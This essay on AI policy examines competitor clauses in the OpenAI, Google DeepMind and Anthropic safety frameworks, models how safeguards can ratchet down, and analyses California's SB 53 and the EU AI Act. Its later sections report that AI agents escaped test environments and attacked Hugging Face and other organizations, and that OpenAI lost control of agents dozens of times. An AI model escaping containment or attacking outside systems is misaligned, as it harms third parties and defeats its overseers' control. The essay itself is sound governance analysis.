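The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated April 15, 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and no later version appears to have replaced it by early December. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before releasing a model with "High" capability in one of these areas, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently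 minimize" the risk. If a model has "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development.

OpenAI added the competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in the 2025 update. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The clause itself is a little wider, because it also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it. OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment.

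| What OpenAI must do before lowering a safeguard | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| "Rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this | Only the evidence OpenAI chooses to publish |
| Assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | Very little |
| Publicly acknowledge the change | Whether OpenAI has made a statement |
| Keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim | As much as OpenAI shares |

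OpenAI checks all four itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

The fourth condition is valuable because it requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than a careless rival, not just copy it. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with very weak ones. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, it is also hard to tell how far OpenAI has departed from the framework.

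Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions through its advisory group, which must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release raises that baseline, and the group might then decide that weaker safeguards are good enough. The four conditions apply when OpenAI lowers the level of safeguards it requires, but they don't clearly apply when the group finds that weaker safeguards meet the existing requirement. OpenAI might therefore never have to acknowledge the change.

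OpenAI's capability thresholds are better protected from competitors' actions than the safeguards they trigger, which can change in response to what rivals do. OpenAI measures how much a model would help a novice weapon-maker compared with the tools available in 2021. If a rival releases a dangerous model in 2026, that baseline stays the same, so OpenAI's next model doesn't count as harmless by comparison.

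Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The clause's four conditions restrict OpenAI only when it gives a rival's conduct as its reason for loosening the framework, and it can revise the whole document for other reasons. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, found the company's argument for this change "entirely unpersuasive" (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

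### Google DeepMind's recommendations to the industry

Google DeepMind organizes its framework around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the February 2025 version as *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). In that version, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the industry as a whole, because they would do much less for society if only some developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

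This reasoning applies especially well to protection against theft. Suppose three companies have models that could help design a weapon, and one keeps its model on a poorly guarded server. A thief will steal that one, however much the other two spend on security. A company that adopts strong security alone may therefore protect the public very little, and it may also fall behind because strong security slows its researchers down.

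If every developer waits for the others, nobody adopts the safeguard, even if they all want it. Google DeepMind did not specify how many others must act first, how similar their measures must be or who decides. This also makes its condition harder to observe than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering an existing requirement, whereas Google DeepMind could leave a recommended safeguard unadopted without having any change to announce.

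Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the latest, on April 17, 2026. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes several changes, including a higher security standard against insiders, well-resourced criminal groups and other non-state attackers. The changes it summarizes don't include removing the framework's dependence on other developers, so that condition probably still applies. The higher standard suggests that Google DeepMind doesn't always wait for other developers before raising its own standards. The analysis also found that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

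### Anthropic's retreat from a promise to pause alone

Anthropic initially made a stricter promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing while its rivals continued.

From the beginning, the promise had an exception for other developers' conduct. In 2023 Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version extended the exception to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

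On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and made this exception part of its basic structure. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as commitments it would keep on its own. The version in force, 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect on July 8. Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

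Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also says the old policy applied "without regard to" whether others did the same, but this description leaves out the 2024 footnote.

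The difference between the plan and the recommendation grows as the danger does.

| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present classifiers, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
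| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Automating AI research | Finish ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test its models' behavior | A strong argument that even leading states and the company's own chief executive could not misuse the models |

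In the first case, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. It also promises safeguards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it introduced to block help with such weapons. This gives the public a minimum standard tied to a known date, which stays the same even if a rival is careless. In the last case, Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees".

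### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic has also made commitments that become stricter when its rivals behave well. All but one apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment to delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.

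Because of the word "all", the second commitment does not apply if two rivals have excellent safeguards and a third has poor ones, although Anthropic could still match the two careful rivals. If the third is also close behind, the commitment about having a lead doesn't apply either. Anthropic's promises to delay therefore apply when it has a comfortable lead or the whole industry is careful, but not in a close race with one careless competitor, where commercial pressure to cut safeguards is likely to be greatest.

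The remaining commitment applies when a rival has introduced a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime. This could still improve safeguards across the industry, because Anthropic would have a reason to adopt such improvements from other companies.

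Anthropic can also change when these commitments begin. It revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, models cross the threshold only if progress speeds up dramatically or if they could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. Doing much of the work that keeps research moving at its usual speed isn't enough. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which is a fair reason, but a narrower definition also postpones the commitments that depend on it.

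When Anthropic relies on the argument that others already pose the risk, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' in a Risk Report, a public assessment it issues every three to six months. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

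Anthropic's procedures are more demanding than OpenAI's in some respects, because two bodies besides management have to agree. But OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a careless rival, and Anthropic has no equivalent rule for a close race.

The strongest reply to Anthropic is that a promise to stop even if rivals continued was valuable because keeping it could set the company back. The promise gave Anthropic a reason to build safeguards early, since unfinished safeguards would hold up its next model, and gave rivals some assurance that Anthropic would not exploit their caution. Anthropic calls the first benefit a "forcing function" and hopes to preserve it by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress. However, it does not treat those goals as hard commitments, so missing one would cause some embarrassment but would not delay a model.

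Critics also dispute that the world benefits when a careful company stays at the front of the race. In November the Future of Life Institute and Tegmark criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Every developer can call itself the careful one, so the same argument could justify all of them in continuing. Anthropic answers that its departure would not stop the others. That may be true, but it supports making the industry's rules binding, and Anthropic itself concludes that third-party oversight of all leading developers is probably the best solution.

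### When one company's restraint adds little

The three frameworks share an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. The argument is that if anyone can download a model that gives instructions for a weapon, a second company that refuses to give the same instructions protects nobody and only inconveniences legitimate researchers. Whether the argument is right depends on how the harm happens.

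In an invented example, three companies, A, B and C, have safeguards that stop 90, 80 and 60 percent of dangerous attempts, respectively. The table compares the attackers' chance of success before and after A and B lower their safeguards to C's level.

| What the attackers do | Success with safeguards at 90, 80 and 60 | Success with all three at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the weakest model | 40% | 40% |
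| Choose one of the three at random | 23% | 40% |
| Try all three, with independent chances of success | 57% | 78% |

In the first row, A's extra care achieves nothing. Even if A improved its safeguards to 99 percent, the attackers would still go to C and succeed 40 percent of the time. The marginal-risk argument is correct in this case.

It fails in the other two rows. Many attackers will not know which model is weakest, or will use the one they already pay for. Persistent attackers can try each model in turn, and they fail only if all three safeguards hold. With the original safeguards, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43 percent. If each safeguard held 60 percent of the time, that chance would fall to 22 percent.

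The third row also describes accidents better than the first does. If each company runs a powerful model on its own computers, any of those models might escape control or sabotage its developer's work. C's poor monitoring does not make A's model safer, so each company's weaker safeguards add to the danger. Amodei (2026) similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains and examines it. A developer can reasonably cite its rivals when the danger is information they have already made available, but it has a much weaker case when the danger comes from its own model's behavior.

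### How safeguards ratchet down

Suppose each of the three companies is allowed to lower its safeguards to match those of its least careful rival, and does so because safeguards cost money.

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| A and B match C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C cuts its safeguards to rush out a new model | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| A and B match C again | 50 | 50 | 50 |
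| C repairs its safeguards | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| C sees that A and B are at 50 and matches them | 50 | 50 | 50 |

C's temporary lapse has a permanent effect, even though none of the companies has broken its framework. By the time C recovers, A and B are at 50, and C can cite them as a reason to return there.

OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the rival prevents part of this. If A and B have to remain one point above C, they stop at 61 and then at 51. If all three companies follow the rule and measure one another accurately, the least careful of them cannot use it to go lower, because no other company is less careful. The minimum can then fall only if a company lowers its safeguards in a way the rule does not allow. But the rule does not require A and B to restore their safeguards after C recovers, so their safeguards can stay lower after each lapse.

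Accurate measurement is also a strong assumption. Companies keep many safeguards secret, while users often publicize ways around them, so a rival's protection can easily look weaker than it is. Suppose each company underestimates its rivals by ten points and tries to stay five points above them. C is at 60, but A thinks it is at 50 and moves to 55. C now thinks A is at 45 and moves to 50. B thinks C is at 40 and moves to 45. Each company believes it is more careful than the rival it is responding to, yet the level falls by five points at every step. The level keeps falling as long as the error is larger than the margin. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore as important as its requirement to stay ahead.

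The condition about overall risk should stop most of these cuts, because they clearly increase the attackers' success in the second and third rows of the earlier table. The word "meaningfully" weakens the condition. If attackers choose a model at random, a cut of three points by one company raises their average success by one percentage point, which the company might honestly call too small to matter. But ten such cuts would take A from 90 to 60 and raise the attackers' success from 23 to 33 percent.

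A few changes to the rules would stop the ratchet. If A compared every cut with the total risk on a fixed date, it would have to count all ten cuts together. If A had to restore its safeguards once C recovered, a temporary lapse by C would not weaken them permanently. A fixed minimum, such as Anthropic's promise about its first classifiers, would limit how far safeguards could fall even if both rules failed. An outside body that measured all three companies' safeguards could correct their misjudgments, but the companies would have to show it information they now keep from one another.

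### Whether a developer has used such a term

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by early December 2026. The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not invoked its clause, because its framework requires a public acknowledgment.

OpenAI came close to the situation in which the clause would be most useful. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but a rival's carelessness could have given it grounds to relax its requirements. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any such change. The following month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than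 people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost".

In its July policy, Anthropic still says that a situation in which one developer pauses while reckless rivals go ahead "has not yet arisen". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims about the danger of its models acting against human interests. These cover matters such as the models' covert capabilities and the company's monitoring, and none is a comparison with competitors.

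However, Anthropic in a sense did not need to invoke its old exception, which allowed it to lower its safeguards after a rival had behaved badly. In February, before any rival had met that condition, Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its promise to pause alone. Its fear of what competitors might do had already affected its commitments.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll. Judging by the criticism about self-building AI, this seems to have concerned the threshold for automated research, which would also bring the promises about competitors into effect. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. CNN reported the decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to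 improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

The two pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impractical for any company to stop alone, since each company stopped something, at least for a time. But they are weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay. Pausing general release does not by itself stop a developer from training new models or using them in its own research. A company with a lead also loses less by pausing than one that is behind.

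### The proposal for limits agreed among labs

In September, OpenAI called for shared global standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. On November 30, the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were more specific. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

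A shared limit would reverse the effect of a competitor clause. In the three-company example, C's weak safeguards allow A and B to weaken theirs. Under a shared limit, C would have to improve its safeguards before building a more capable model, and A and B would not have to fear C overtaking them by neglecting safety.

An agreement on shared limits works only if competitors comply. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules are necessary so that careful labs don't fall behind. A lab that accepts a limit for that reason has the same reason to abandon it when a competitor ignores the limit. The agreement would then become a competitor clause without OpenAI's four conditions.

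OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a version that might avoid this. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards. Under the proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each lab could adopt common limits on its own and promise not to cross each one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A promise that each lab makes separately need not end when another lab breaks its own, but whether it would survive depends on wording that nobody has yet published.

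The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If a model consistently gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here is about 2.08. Labs might agree, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below 6 on a certain set of texts until they had met a safety condition.

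Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that labs already track. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. An employee of METR thought it was much better than measuring computing power alone, because a large part of recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A lab under a limit on computing power could keep improving its models by finding more efficient methods, but a limit on perplexity would count those gains.

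Kaplan replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant by getting rewards for good results. Labs would measure perplexity before this stage, so a lab could stop the first stage just above the agreed limit, spend far more on the second and release a much stronger model without breaking its promise. It might also leave the kinds of text the labs had agreed to test on out of its training data, so that the model scored worse than its ability warranted.

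In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable models that had the same perplexity before post-training. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading labs followed the same pattern, a limit that completely fixed perplexity would slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov was unsure that the result would apply to those labs, particularly if the limit made them put all their effort into post-training, in which case progress could be faster than the estimate implies.

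These objections are serious for a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki's proposal allowed for other measurements. Kaplan did not reject pacing. He wrote that Anthropic was eager to work on shared measures, and he published the company's record of falling loss in return for OpenAI's. Each lab now has a better idea of how quickly the other's models are improving, but neither has a comparable measure of the other's safeguards, which a company would need before it could honestly invoke a competitor clause.

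## California and EU rules that refer back to the industry

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union also regulates the most advanced models, and since August it has been able to fine developers who break its rules. Both laws make it harder for a company to drop a promise. But California lets each company write the framework it must follow, and the EU relies on ideas such as the "state of the art", which leading companies help to define.

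### The duty to follow a framework

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The term covers companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

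A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The search for phones at an Ohio mosque would fall outside the law, no matter how many people it covered.

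In SB 53, the California Legislature built on what companies were already doing, noting in its findings that the major developers had made frameworks "an industry best practice". Each framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators. The law sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and does not specify how good a safeguard must be.

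Another of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company could probably comply just by explaining that it reviews such practices once a year and adopts those it finds useful. Whether the industry became more careful or careless, the company would still have to follow its own framework rather than the industry's practices.

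If a developer promises in its framework to "follow industry-consensus best practices," California's SB 53 requires it to do so, but what it must do changes as the industry's accepted practices change. The law does not define the phrase or appoint anyone to decide when a consensus exists.

### Weakening a safeguard and complying with the new text

Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before any release, outside specialists will spend four weeks trying to get past its bioweapon safeguards. The developer finishes a model on June 1, just after a competitor has released one. On June 9, after a week of testing, management changes "four weeks" to "one week" in the framework, and the company releases the model the next day.

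If the change is "material", the developer has 30 days, until July 9, to publish the new framework and a justification. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval, and SB 53 sets no standard for the justification.

| What the developer does | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases after one week without changing the framework | Violation |
| Changes the framework, tests for one week, and publishes the new text and its reasons on time | Probably no violation |
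| Publishes the new text without reasons, or after the deadline | Violation |
| Truthfully explains that a competitor released first | Probably no violation |
| Gives a materially false reason | Violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| Replaces "four weeks" with "appropriate outside testing" and explains why | Probably no violation, and later breaches become hard to prove |

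The result in the second row is only probable, because the old promise may still be on the developer's website when it releases the model. The attorney general could argue that the published text binds the developer until a new version replaces it. The developer could answer that the 30-day rule makes little sense if a modified framework has no effect until publication.

The developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the release, describing how far outside evaluators were involved and what steps the company took to fulfill its framework. If the four-week promise were still online when the developer claimed in the report to have followed its published framework, the claim would be misleading.

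Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers, and about 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue. The law does not specify whether one release under the wrong rules counts as one violation or several.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The maximum penalty was once $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether they followed their own protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not require these audits.

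### An accusation that OpenAI broke its own rules

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53, committing to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but added that they then have to follow them.

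OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that document has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI had also disputed an earlier accusation about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) reported in February.

If the Midas Project is right, a company can get into legal trouble for breaking a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI could delete the tiers from its framework and publish a reason, and they would then no longer bind it for future models. Deleting them would not undo any violation it had already committed.

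It is also unclear which document the state can enforce. OpenAI's competitor clause is in the Preparedness Framework. If only the Governance Framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could weaken the older document without giving the state a reason for the change. The attorney general could argue that both documents fit the law's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks.

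### The July hack and California's response

In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

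The following month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company had once opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

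### "State of the art" in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says these rules concern a small number of companies with the most advanced models. These companies must evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

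The Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or choose another way, as Meta did. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two other chairs drafted the safety chapter. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued that the Code turned the Act's general requirements into concrete standards and would probably push companies toward safer practices.

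Signatories accept in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, though they may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. The state of the art is a floating reference because it changes as methods improve. In the earlier example of safeguards that stop 90, 80 and 60 percent of dangerous attempts, a competitor clause could let the best company fall toward 60, but a state-of-the-art rule should push the other two toward 90.

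If the best company then cut its safeguards to 60, the better method would still exist, so the standard should not fall. However, the leading developers do much of the research on safeguards for their own models, and a company that keeps a better method secret prevents regulators from expecting it of others. A state-of-the-art safeguard can also still be inadequate if the best method known fails 10 percent of the time.

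The Code also lets companies rely on comparisons with other models. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluations, but the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for a model they can show is "similarly safe" to another. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies can also skip publishing summaries of a model's safety documents if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

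The exemption saves pointless work when a company makes a small change to a model that outsiders have thoroughly tested. But letting a company compare each new model with the last exempt one would be dangerous. If a safeguard became two percentage points less effective with each of five successive models, it would fall from 90 to 80 percent effective without a new outside evaluation. Comparing every new model with one that outsiders had fully evaluated would prevent this.

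### Who can change the rules

The Act also relies on technical standards that European standards bodies are still writing at the Commission's request. Employees of AI companies sit on the committees that write them. A company that follows an official standard can generally presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers.

Slow work on standards has already affected another part of the Act. Rules for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most of these systems. The start date would then have depended on the progress of committees that include the companies the rules restrict, giving those companies a reason to slow the work down. In negotiations in 2026, the European Parliament and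 the member governments favored fixed dates instead.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. The Act's duties for these models began that August, and the Commission got its enforcement powers a year later, as planned.

| Standard | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | The California Legislature and governor; Congress can override it |
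| A developer's framework under SB 53 | The developer, which must publish material changes and its reasons |
| "Industry-consensus best practices" | No single body; it depends on what developers accept |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member governments, on a proposal from the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Experts, companies and others, in a process that the Commission's AI Office oversees |
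| European technical standards | Standards bodies, whose committees include company employees |
| "State of the art" | Anyone who develops a better method |

California treats federal rules on incident reporting more cautiously than company frameworks. State officials may let developers follow a federal rule instead of California's, but only if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent" or stricter. If the federal rule later falls below that standard, the officials must withdraw their permission. SB 53 sets no similar minimum for a developer's revised framework.

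### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Since August 2, the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission's first cases may concern the summer's hacks, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. In October the AI Office asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

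Stanciuc (2026) wrote on December 6 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations into the two companies could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers dispute the Act's reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests.

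The Commission has two good replies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organizations. The Act also requires companies to assess systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

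The companies could answer that a real-world test must be planned, and that their tests were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. That reading is reasonable, but it would reward a company for containing its models badly. The Commission's case is probably strongest for a version of a model already on the European market, because the developer has continuing duties there. It is weaker for an experimental model that nobody has sold. If the companies win, the EU may struggle to enforce safeguards that matter mainly during development.

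### How the references can form a circle

OpenAI's Pentagon contract permits "all lawful purposes", so its limits depend on the law. One such law, California's SB 53, requires a developer to follow its own framework. That framework may let the developer lower a safeguard because a competitor has a weaker one, and the competitor's framework may contain the same term. If both frameworks contain it, the legal standard the contract refers to depends on what the companies are already doing.

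Suppose a supplier's contract requires it to keep "all safeguards required by law", and its framework requires four weeks of outside testing. A competitor stops outside testing, and the supplier cites this to justify cutting its own testing to one week. One week now satisfies SB 53 and therefore the contract. The customer gets less protection, even though neither the statute nor the contract has changed.

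This circularity can be more direct in federal contracts. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body, so a contract may defer to a law that itself gives way to the contract. Permission to use a model for all lawful purposes would rarely create a strict conflict, because it doesn't require the developer to break its framework. A duty to adjust safety filters whenever the government asks, which Google reportedly accepted, could create one.

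SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU AI Act does not cover AI solely for military use, so neither law is likely to add much to the limits in the Pentagon contracts.

No known dispute has depended on such a circular reference. Most laws that a contract refers to, such as those on murder or wiretapping, do not take their content from AI companies. The reference is also circular only if the framework that California can enforce contains a competitor clause or relies on one.

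SB 53 lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public, but only if a source "other than a foundation model" provides it. If a competitor's chatbot gives out instructions for a weapon, the developer cannot cite that chatbot to argue that its own model adds no catastrophic risk. It could perhaps cite a website where someone had posted the chatbot's answer.

### Disclosure as a cost of rewriting

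The best defense of SB 53 is that it discourages developers from rewriting their frameworks but still allows it. A president may be able to depart from an executive order without telling anyone, whereas a developer in California must publish any material change and explain it. This duty raises *c*, the earlier model's cost of changing the standard. It also leaves a record, so if a company makes ten small cuts to its safeguards, readers can compare the first version with the last.

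*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI develops too quickly for legislators to know in advance which rules will work. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose their evidence. The government can check that evidence and use it in later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Brookings, a research institute, likewise describes California's approach as requiring transparency first and using the evidence to support later regulation.

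The developer also cannot safely give a false reason for a change. In the testing example, management could admit that it wanted to catch up with a competitor, which might worry customers and staff. If it claimed that one week of testing was as good as four, against the advice of its own specialists, it would risk a penalty for a misleading statement. Employees responsible for assessing safety risks could take the evidence to the attorney general, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation.

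California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July hack shows how a state can use a company's public assurances against it. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and the security of its test environments. The caption cites state unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, though the unfair competition law can also cover violations of other statutes. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

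The lawsuit also shows how difficult it is to check what a company discloses. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted only to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of withholding details of other incidents and answering subpoenas mostly with public information, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

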